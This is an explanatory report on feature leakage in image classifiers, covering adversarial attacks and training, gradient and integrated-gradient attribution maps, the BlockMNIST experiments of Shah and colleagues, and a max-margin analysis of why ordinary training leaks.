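# Feature leakage in adversarially trained image classifiers

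## Classifiers, adversarial attacks and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Feature leakage is a fault in which the classifier's score for a class responds to something in the picture that is informative only in other pictures or for other classes. Researchers named this fault in 2021. An adversarial attack is a small change to an image, chosen to make the classifier err. Feature leakage is relevant to the hope that classifiers that withstand such attacks base their decisions on the right parts of the picture.

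### From pixels to probabilities

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so each one is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A neural network passes the list through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step between them (often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). At the end stands one raw score per class, the logit. Write $f_i(x)$ for the logit of class $i$ on image $x$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

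$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. A class's probability can also rise just because the other logits fell. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits rather than probabilities to generate images of what a network had learned about a class.

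Training needs a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss $\ell(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the network gives the correct class $y$. The loss is near zero when this probability is near 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls toward 0. Ordinary training repeatedly nudges the network's weights in the direction that lowers the average loss on the training images.

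### Attacks and their budgets

An attack adds a change $\delta$ to the image, and a budget $\varepsilon$ caps its size. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

In a four-pixel image, changing the pixels by 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 gives an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 0.2. Changing only one pixel, by 0.2, gives a size of 0.2 in both norms. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 therefore allows the small change to every pixel but not the larger change to one, while an L2 budget of 0.2 allows both. On CIFAR-10, the common budgets are 8/255 (about 0.031) for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 pixel values has an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget.

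*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such faint changes to many small contributions adding up. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the score rises by almost 1, though no single pixel changes noticeably. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear near any given image for the same method to work.

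Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\big)$$

In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a last step, clipping the result so that it remains a valid image. On MNIST handwritten digits, with a large limit of 0.25 on the change to each pixel, FGSM fooled one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks on 89.4% of images.

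Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies FGSM in many small steps. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes a short step that raises the loss, projects the image back into the budget if the step overshot, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Each step follows the gradient's sign in L-infinity attacks and can follow the gradient itself in L2 attacks, where the projection shortens any total change longer than $\varepsilon$ to that length. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but they could not rule out rare, isolated points where the loss is far higher.

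### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Adversarial training sets the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem, with $\theta$ for the network's weights:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, each round runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights on the attacked images, with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an even mix of clean and FGSM images, which cut their MNIST network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, with large perturbation budgets, networks trained only against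 FGSM overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and it depends on both. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, but at a budget of 8/255 it scored 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Adversarially trained networks are still much more accurate under attack than ordinary ones. Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and attacked both with PGD at an L2 budget of 0.5. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 0.36% for the ordinary network and from 85% to 64.6% for the adversarially trained one.

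Results have improved since 2017, but the gap remains. Ten CIFAR-10 models that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from a public leaderboard have robust accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69% at 8/255. Robust models also still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary models, and *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that this is true even when the architecture is the same.

### Input gradients

Robust accuracy measures how often a classifier labels attacked images correctly, but it doesn't show which pixels the classifier's scores depend on. Researchers study this with attribution methods, which give each pixel a number meant to express its contribution to an output.

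The simplest attribution map is the input gradient. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, the weights show which pixels matter. Simonyan and colleagues extended this idea to deep networks by treating the logit near a given image as roughly a weighted sum whose weights are its gradient, $\nabla_x f_i(x)$. The logit is most sensitive to small changes in the pixels where the gradient is largest in size, and a saliency map displays that size for each pixel. The researchers used such maps to locate objects in ImageNet photographs, with a network trained only on class labels. Their error rate was 46.4% in a competition whose winner, trained on the objects' positions, had 29.9%. So even ordinary networks' gradients carried some information about where the object was.

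In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) later stated the assumption behind this practice, that pixels with larger input gradients matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. This assumption needs evidence, because a gradient describes how the output responds to tiny changes around one image, while the assumption is about which pixels the prediction depends on.

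Attacks normally follow the gradient of the loss, while saliency maps normally show the gradient of one logit. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss connects them:

$$\nabla_x \ell(x,y) = \sum_j p_j(x)\,\nabla_x f_j(x) \;-\; \nabla_x f_y(x)$$

Each class's logit contributes to the loss gradient in proportion to the class's predicted probability. A class with a predicted probability of 0.001 adds only a thousandth of its logit's gradient, so even if that logit responds strongly to a patch of the image, the effect on the loss gradient would be very small.

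### Integrated gradients

Gradients also miss an input's contribution when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no credit, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

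Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path. One picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any input (for images, usually a black picture), fades gradually from the baseline to the real image, and computes the gradient at each stage. The attribution of pixel $i$ to an output $F$ is the average gradient along the way times the pixel's total change:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

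In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in the input, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. For real networks, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

The method satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions of all pixels sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output on the image and on the baseline, where the output can be a logit or a probability. If a logit is 9 on a photograph and 1 on the black baseline, the attributions sum to 8. Completeness fixes only this total, so a map with 8 on the object and zero elsewhere is complete, and so is a map with 8 on the object, 3 in one corner of the background and −3 in another. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph gets an attribution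 of zero whatever the network does with it, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable axioms. Other researchers have since found counterexamples, according to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), whose *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives stricter sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Integrated gradients is a well-motivated convention for dividing credit, though other conventions divide it differently.

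### Why robust models seemed to use the right features

The expectation grew out of an account of what adversarial training takes away, set out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The paper describes a toy problem with two classes. One strong feature agrees with the class 95% of the time, and thousands of weak features are each very slightly correlated with it. A classifier that averages the weak features is more than 99% accurate, but an attacker can reverse their correlation with the class by shifting each one a little, and accuracy then drops below 1%. With 10,000 weak features, a shift of about 0.06 is enough, on a scale where the strong feature is either 1 or −1. A classifier that relies on the strong feature alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this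 problem without the attack has at most 19% accuracy under it.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this into general definitions. A feature is any function $f$ that maps an image to a number, and the label $y$ is 1 or −1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if the correlation stays positive after the attacker has done the worst the budget allows, so that $\mathbb{E}[\inf_\delta y f(x+\delta)]$ is positive too. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. (The terms are not uniform across the field. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, call a feature robust when its attribution stays about the same from image to image.)

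Their best-known experiment showed that non-robust features carry real information. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a new target class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of normal, correctly labelled test images correctly when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when a fixed rule replaced each class with another. Ordinary training data gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. The 43.7% is stronger evidence because the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class under the fixed rule. With random classes, a little of the visible, robust information can still help predict the new labels. Gabriel Goh measured this effect and named it "robust feature leakage", which is unrelated to the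 feature leakage covered in this report.

Not every attack works through such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights, and Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such attacks. Still, their account predicted that adversarial training would make a network rely on sturdier signals, which people can mostly see as well, because ordinary training uses any signal that helps, while adversarial training penalizes reliance on brittle ones.

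Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The ordinary gradients looked like noise, while the robust ones followed the outlines of the objects. They argued that because people ignore small pixel changes, a network trained to ignore them too has gradients left mainly in directions that people notice. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) shows a similar pattern in adversarially trained face classifiers, whose gradients trace the eyes, nose and mouth.

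It is unclear how much this visual evidence proves. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) used a measurement instead, comparing the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the inputs that a model groups together. Even the most robust models scored only slightly above chance.

Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the predictions, the loss and the outcome of any attack on the loss also stay the same. But it changes the gradient of every logit. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients at will without affecting its loss or accuracy, and presents adversarial training as protection, since the attack itself depends on the gradients. This argument is reasonable for the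 loss gradient, but adversarial training does not constrain a function shared by all the logits, because such a function does not affect the loss. Experiments would be needed to show whether training produces such functions.

A robust feature can still be the wrong one for a classifier to use. If every cow in the training set stands in a green pasture, the green is useful for predicting the label "cow", and a change of 8/255 per pixel will not remove it. The green is therefore a robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues.

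Photographs make it hard to test whether a classifier that resists attacks bases its decisions on the right part of the image, because nobody knows for certain which pixels it should need. Sundararajan and colleagues met this problem with a picture of a butterfly on a leaf. Integrated gradients attributed part of the prediction to the leaf, which may really have helped the network classify the image. They could find no empirical test that distinguished the network's errors from the attribution method's. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by building images in which they had placed the informative part themselves.

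## What feature leakage means and how BlockMNIST revealed it

Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST from the MNIST handwritten digits. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block contains a digit, 0 or 1, which determines the image's class. The null block contains a square with two diagonals, and this pattern is the same in every image. The signal block is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

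As in photographs, the object of interest in a BlockMNIST image can appear in different places and shares simple patterns such as edges with its surroundings. A network therefore can't find the digit just by detecting lines. But unlike the leaf in the butterfly photograph, the null block certainly can't help to identify the class, so if pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction, the large gradients should fall on the digit.

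### What the gradients showed

Shah and colleagues trained two kinds of network on these images: ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler design in which every pixel has its own weights. They trained each kind normally and also adversarially with PGD, using an L2 budget of 2 for the ResNet18 and 4 for the MLP. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 2 lets an attacker add a faint digit of 100 pixels, each at a fifth of full brightness.

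Both the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Shah and colleagues concluded that the predictions depend only on the signal block. They checked this by setting every pixel of the null block to zero, and the predicted class stayed the same on almost every image.

They then computed the gradient of the predicted class's logit. Large gradients covered both the digit and the null block in the ordinary networks of both kinds, but only the digit in the adversarially trained networks.

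To compare the networks, the researchers ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, took the top few percent, and computed the share that lay in the null block, averaged over the test images. This share would be half if the ranking were random and zero if all the signal block's pixels ranked first. For both designs, it was much higher in the ordinary networks than in the adversarially trained ones. The measure uses only the order of the pixels, so it doesn't show how strong the gradients on the null block are relative to those on the digit.

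### Keeping the digit in one place

An accurate network can respond to the null block even though the block's pixels cannot help it classify the image. Shah and colleagues proposed that this happens because the digit occupies the same location in about half of the other images. They hypothesized that the gradients of ordinary networks highlight locations that are informative in other images as well as those that are informative in the given image, which they called feature leakage.

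They tested the idea with a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always on top and the null pattern below. On these images, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the digit and left the null block dark, and the share of top-ranked pixels in the null block was much lower than on BlockMNIST. The result also counts against the rival explanation that the null pattern attracts gradients since its lines look like pen strokes, because BlockMNIST-Top contains the same lines.

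A ResNet18 that has learned to recognise digits at the top of an image mostly fails to recognise them at the bottom, even though a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture. When Shah and colleagues moved the digits, networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top scored 100% on images with the digit at the top but about 55% on images with the digit at the bottom, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers attribute this to the digits lying close to the image's border and to the last layer of a ResNet taking in a large part of the picture, which lets the network learn where a pattern is as well as what it looks like.

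Networks trained without digits at the bottom could hardly recognize one there, and their gradients there were also weak. Ordinary networks that had to recognize digits in both positions responded to both. Leakage therefore seems to be a by-product of an ability that the task demands, though the ability doesn't require leakage, because the adversarially trained networks also recognized digits in both positions almost perfectly.

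Shah and colleagues considered whether the poor gradients of ordinary networks might instead be left over from the random initial weights. On four other image datasets, the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before it, and the two were uncorrelated. The gradients therefore come from training itself. They also proved a theorem about leakage in a simplified version of BlockMNIST.

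### Other digits and other attribution methods

A result on zeros and ones might depend on those two shapes, so the researchers repeated the experiment with two other pairs of digits and with all ten.

| Digits | Classes | Training budget, ResNet18 | Training budget, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 | L2, 2 | L2, 4 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | L2, 2.5 | L2, 2.5 |
| 3 and 7 | 2 | L-infinity, 0.15 | L-infinity, 0.15 |
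| 0 to 9 | 10 | L2, 3 | L2, 3 |

In every version, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The experiment with 3 and 7 used L-infinity attacks in training, so the effect is not limited to L2 attacks. The leakage in ordinary networks also disappeared in every version when the digit was always on top.

The fault could also lie in the plain gradient method, so Shah and colleagues tried integrated gradients and four other attribution methods. Guided backpropagation discards negative values at each layer as it computes gradients backward through the network. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Occlusion covers small patches one at a time and records how much the score changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back through the network, dividing it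 at each layer among the units that contributed to it.

On ordinary networks trained on BlockMNIST, all five methods highlighted the null block along with the digit. On networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top, and on adversarially trained networks, they highlighted only the digit, with exceptions that all involve LRP on the ResNet18:

- On the ordinary network, LRP highlighted only the null block in some images.
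- On the network trained with the digit always on top, LRP highlighted the null block too.
- On the adversarially trained network, LRP was the only method that still showed leakage.

LRP followed the general pattern on the MLPs, and the other four methods agreed with each other on the same ResNet18 networks. LRP most likely works poorly on ResNet18, though Shah and colleagues did not investigate why. The comparison also uses example maps rather than measured shares.

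Occlusion is the most informative of the five here because it uses no gradients. It covers part of the image and measures the change in the score directly. If covering parts of the null block changes the score, the score depends to some extent on the pattern there, which seems to conflict with the blanking test.

### Sensitivity and reliance

The conflict comes from confusing a classifier's sensitivity to a region of an image with its reliance on that region. The classifier is sensitive to the region if changing the pixels there would change its score, and relies on it if it uses what is currently there to make its decision.

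Suppose a simple classifier scores each block: 1 for the digit 1, −1 for the digit 0, and 0 for the null pattern. It adds the two scores and predicts "1" if the sum is positive. If the top block is the digit 1 and the bottom block is null, the sum is 1 + 0 = 1. A small increase in either score would raise the sum by the same amount, so a gradient map would highlight both blocks equally, even though the classifier doesn't rely on the null block, which adds nothing to the sum.

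Suppose instead that the null pattern produces a reading of 0.3. The sum becomes 1.3 for images of a 1 and −0.7 for images of a 0, so all the answers are still correct. If a blank block produces a reading of 0, blanking the null block changes the sums to 1 and −1, and the answers stay the same. But before blanking, the null pattern contributed 0.3 to each sum. High accuracy and an unchanged answer after blanking are therefore good evidence that the decision doesn't rely on the null block, but they don't show whether the logit does. Shah and colleagues tested whether blanking changed the predicted class, and their occlusion maps suggest that the logits of ordinary networks did depend on the null pattern.

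Shah and colleagues conceded that sensitivity to the null block seems natural in hindsight, but they worried that it could mislead people who use attribution maps to find which part of an image led to a decision. These people will see the null pattern highlighted and may conclude that it was highly relevant, even though it had no bearing on the class.

A gradient also measures sensitivity only to very small changes. A whole digit drawn in the null block would probably affect the adversarially trained networks too, because they have learned to recognize digits in both places. The ordinary networks differ in their response to faint traces.

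More exact terms for these differences come from Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, who define several ways in which a feature can be irrelevant. A feature $x_j$ is globally irrelevant to a function $f$ if changing it never changes the output, whatever the other features are. It is locally irrelevant at an image $x$ if this holds for all inputs close to $x$. It is pointwise irrelevant at $x$ if the derivative there is zero:

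$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j} = 0$$

For well-behaved functions, global irrelevance implies local irrelevance, which implies pointwise irrelevance, but the implications don't run the other way. All of these definitions concern the function alone. Raskutti and colleagues set them against definitions that involve the data. A feature is conditionally irrelevant in the statistical sense if it carries no information about the class $Y$ beyond what the other features already provide:

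$$Y \perp x_j \mid x_{-j}$$

Here $x_{-j}$ stands for all the features except $x_j$. A feature is irrelevant in terms of risk if the best achievable error is just as low without it.

Across BlockMNIST as a whole, the bottom half of the image is relevant in terms of risk. A classifier that saw only the top half would have to guess whenever the digit was at the bottom, so it would be about 75% accurate. The bottom half therefore can't be globally irrelevant to an accurate classifier's output. But when the digit is on top, the bottom half adds no information and can be locally irrelevant. This would be true of the simple classifier above if it ignored readings between -0.5 and 0.5, because small changes to a null reading of 0 or 0.3 would then have no effect. Leakage in the 2021 sense means that the function lacks this local irrelevance.

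An example by Raskutti and colleagues helps explain why test accuracy doesn't expose the problem. Two features are always equal, and a function takes their average. Once one feature is known, the other adds no information, yet the function depends on both. When both features are 0, its value is 0, but changing one of them to 2 raises the value to 1. The data never contain such an unequal pair, so the function's accuracy on the data doesn't show this dependence. Similarly, the null pattern in BlockMNIST never varies. Test images contain no faint strokes in the null block, so a network that responds to such strokes loses no accuracy.

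A map with a clean null block is not conclusive either. Raskutti and colleagues point out that integrated gradients gives zero to any feature the function does not depend on along the path from the baseline to the image, but that a zero does not prove independence, because positive and negative gradients along the path can cancel. With a black baseline, black pixels also get no attribution, so the map can show the drawn lines of the null pattern but not the dark gaps where a digit's strokes might appear. On the null block, integrated gradients therefore comes closer to measuring reliance on the pattern, while the plain gradient measures sensitivity across the whole block.

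### How the definition changed

Under the 2021 definition, a gradient map leaks if it highlights a location that contains information in other images but not in the image being explained. Later papers kept the term and the dataset but changed the definition.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues repeated the demonstration with integrated gradients, because plain gradients are unreliable where the score has levelled off. They placed the null block at random during training and fixed its position in the test images. They described leakage as a model wrongly giving importance to "irrelevant but persistent features" to improve accuracy. The part about accuracy does not fit BlockMNIST well, because the null block contains no information that could improve it.

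Yang and colleagues' more important change was to consider the other classes. They studied a training method that penalizes the input gradient of the labelled class's output, and argued that the model can still respond to features specific to other classes. With ten digits, for example, faint strokes in the null block of an image of a 3 might barely affect the logit for 3 but still raise the logit for 7. A gradient map for the predicted class, like those Shah and colleagues drew, would miss this, so on this view a full test for leakage has to cover the outputs of all the classes. Yang and colleagues used this argument to explain why networks trained with the penalty still leaked in their experiments.

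The newest definition is based on reliance rather than sensitivity. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, define feature leakage as a classifier's reliance on "uninformative artifacts as part of predictive features". They group it with reliance on spurious features and with neural Trojans, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that a small trigger pattern makes the network give a label of the attacker's choice. For all three faults, they compare a corrupted image with a cleansed version and try to make the network process both in the same way.

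This grouping is practical for repairing networks, but the null block differs from Trojan triggers and spurious features because it is not associated with any label. A trigger or spurious feature goes with a particular label in the training data, so a network gains training accuracy by using it. If leakage means that the decision relies on the null block, the 2021 blanking test is evidence against leakage, because the predicted class almost never changed. The case for reliance has to be based on the logits, where integrated gradients attributes part of the score to the null pattern.

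Whether a network leaks can thus depend on the definition. If blanking the null block leaves a network's logits exactly the same, but its gradients in that block are large, the network leaks by the 2021 definition but not by the 2026 one. It also leaks in the broader sense, in which a class's output responds to places or patterns that are informative only in other images or for other classes. That sense also includes the network whose logit for 7 responds to an image of a 3.

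### Other meanings of "leakage"

Two years before BlockMNIST, the online journal Distill published a discussion of Ilyas and colleagues' paper in which some contributors used "feature leakage" to mean that an attack can add features of its target class to the image.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much such features help a classifier learn from the relabelled images. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on those alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy on normal test images when the training images had random target classes, but only 6.81% when a fixed rule had assigned the classes. Guessing gives 10%. Robust features therefore explain part of the result with random classes, but Goh found no sign that they contribute to the result with the fixed rule. Goh called the 23.5% a weak lower bound, since nonlinear features might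 help more.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues described how this can happen. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes any correlation between it and the labels. But an attack that pushes an image toward "cat" can raise the feature slightly, and because the image is then labelled "cat", a small correlation returns.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gave the example of an attack that makes a classifier mistake a dog for a plane. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so the attack may make the image slightly bluer. Nakkiran then designed attacks without such leakage by searching for changes that fool one network while ten others still classify the image correctly. Ordinary PGD attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 also fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the new attacks. A network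 trained on relabelled images from PGD scored 23.7% on normal test images, compared with 2.5% for one trained on relabelled images from Nakkiran's method.

The two settings are similar in that the gradient contains patterns of a class that the image doesn't show. But in the Distill discussion, the leaked features end up in the altered image, where another network can learn from them. The BlockMNIST image is unaltered, and the leakage is in how the network's output responds to it.

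In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath use "label leakage" for a different problem, in which attribution methods that take a class as input reveal information about that class in the map, making the class look more likely than it is. Unlike label leakage, which is a fault of the explanation method, the leakage in BlockMNIST comes mainly from the network, since the same method applied to the same images gives a clean null block after adversarial training.

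## Why ordinary training leaks and how adversarial training can stop it

A network can classify BlockMNIST images perfectly with or without leakage, so accuracy doesn't explain why ordinary training causes leakage. Shah and colleagues looked for the cause in a simplified version of the dataset, where they could calculate which network ordinary training should produce. For adversarial training they offered only a conjecture, but other theorists have proved related results.

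### The simplified data and Theorem 1

An image in the simplified dataset is a row of $d$ blocks, each a short list of numbers. Its label $y$ is 1 or −1. One block $j$, picked at random from the first half of the row, holds the signal $y u^*$, where $u^*$ is a fixed pattern of length 1. Every block also has some noise:

$$x = [\,\eta g_1,\;\dots,\; y u^* + \eta g_j,\;\dots,\;\eta g_d\,], \qquad j \in \{1,\dots,d/2\}$$

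Each $g_i$ is a random vector of length at most 1, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the noise. An empty block in the first half resembles the null block of BlockMNIST, because the signal appears there in other images. Blocks in the second half, like the bottom half of BlockMNIST-Top, never contain a signal.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle r, x\rangle + b)$ and multiplies the result by an output weight $w$. The network's score $f(x)$ is the average of these products over all neurons, and its sign gives the predicted class. In the theory, the number of neurons goes to infinity.

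Many such networks classify every image correctly, and the theory has to predict which of them training will find. Even then, larger scores can still lower the loss, so training keeps enlarging the weights. A fair comparison between networks therefore fixes the length of each neuron's weights $(w, r, b)$ at 1 and uses the margin, the smallest value of $y f(x)$ over all images. Chizat and Bach had shown that if gradient descent on an infinitely wide network of this kind converges, it converges to a network with the largest possible margin.

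Theorem 1 states that if the noise is weak, with $\eta < 1/(10d)$, there is a max-margin network whose loss gradient, on every image, has the same nonzero length on each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is exactly zero on the others. The gradient is nonzero only on blocks that are informative in at least some images, but it doesn't distinguish the block that holds the signal from the empty ones beside it. The theorem reproduces both the leakage on BlockMNIST and the dark null block on BlockMNIST-Top.

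### Ten coordinates

The simplest case has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. Nine of the numbers are 0, and one of the first five is 1 or −1, which is also the label. Write $s = x_1 + \dots + x_5$. The max-margin network needs only two kinds of neuron:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{24}}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(s+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s+1)\Big]$$

For any $s$ between −1 and 1, this equals $s/\sqrt{24}$, or about $0.204\,s$. The network in effect adds up the first five numbers. If the third number is 1, a small change to the first, second, fourth or fifth number affects the score exactly as much as the same change to the third.

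Shah and colleagues' proof compares this network's margin with an upper limit on any network's margin. There are ten possible images, one for each combination of position and sign. A network's margin can't exceed the average of $y f(x)$ over these ten images, and this average can't exceed what the single best neuron achieves alone. Replacing a neuron's unequal weights on the first five numbers with their mean never lowers the average and shortens the weight vector, which leaves room to scale the neuron up. Weights on the last five numbers add length without raising the average. The best neuron therefore weights the first five numbers equally, and it reaches 0.204. The summing network scores 0.204 or −0.204, with the correct sign, on all ten images, so its margin equals the upper limit.

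Theorem 1 states only that a leaking max-margin network exists. In the ten-coordinate case, the argument also shows that every max-margin network leaks, because only the two kinds of neuron in the formula reach the limit.

Ordinary training favors neurons that sum all five positions because each one helps with every image, while a neuron that responds to only one position helps with a fifth of them. The gradient leaks because a summing neuron's output is the same whichever position the signal came from.

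This network is nevertheless robust up to a point. To change its answer, an attacker must bring the sum from 1 to 0. Lowering each of the first five numbers by 0.2 does this, turning (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) into (−0.2, −0.2, 0.8, −0.2, −0.2). The change has an L-infinity size of 0.2 and an L2 size of $0.2\sqrt{5}$, about 0.447. An L-infinity change of $\varepsilon$ moves the sum by at most $5\varepsilon$, and an L2 change of $\varepsilon$ moves it by at most $\sqrt{5}\,\varepsilon$, so the network withstands every L-infinity attack below 0.2 and every L2 attack below 0.447. Its gradient still leaks fully, so this small example proves that robustness at a given budget does not exclude leakage.

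The leakage here is pure sensitivity, so integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline would not detect it at the empty positions.

### The network conjectured for adversarial training

No classifier can withstand attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 on these data, because an attacker with that budget can turn both (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has label 1, and (0, −1, 0, 0, 0), which has label −1, into (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0). For budgets between 0.2 and 0.5, the summing network fails but other networks succeed.

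If adversarial training always finds the worst attack and converges, Shah and colleagues note, it converges to the network with the largest margin on attacked images. They could not calculate this network even for ten coordinates. Conjecture 1 is their guess for L-infinity budgets close to 0.5:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{10\sqrt{40}}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i-1)\Big]$$

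Here each position has its own pair of neurons, and the pair outputs zero as long as $x_i$ lies between −1/3 and 1/3. Lemma 1 states that on every clean image, the gradient of this network is nonzero only at the position that holds the signal. The other positions are at 0, in the middle of the range where their pairs output zero, so a small change there has no effect.

The weights printed in the paper don't fit the stated budget. With a budget $\varepsilon$ above 1/3, an attacker can lower the signal from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$, so that its pair contributes $2-3\varepsilon$ to the sum in the formula, and push the other four positions to $-\varepsilon$, where each contributes $-(3\varepsilon-1)$. The total is $6-15\varepsilon$, which reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, so the attacker wins at any larger budget. Pairs with a threshold of 1/2 would withstand this attack at every budget below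 0.5, so the printed network can't have the largest worst-case margin for budgets between 0.4 and 0.5. Its weights result from setting the threshold equal to a budget of 1/3, so the conjecture may have been printed with the constants for a smaller budget. Lemma 1 is unaffected because it holds for any threshold between 0 and 1.

| | Summing network | One thresholded pair per position |
|---|---|---|
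| Kinds of neuron | 2 | 10 |
| Size of the score on clean images | 0.204 | 0.032 |
| L-infinity limit | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| L2 limit | 0.447 | 0.667 |
| Gradient on a clean image | equal on all five positions | only on the signal |

Shah and colleagues also trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on the ten-coordinate data. The ordinary network's gradients weighted all five positions equally, as Theorem 1 predicts. After adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 0.35, the same design's gradients clearly marked the signal. Both networks classified all the test images correctly. Linear models did too, but their gradients are the same for every image and so cannot single out the signal. The 0.35 budget is above the summing network's limit and below the printed thresholded network's limit, so adversarial training has to give up plain summing here.

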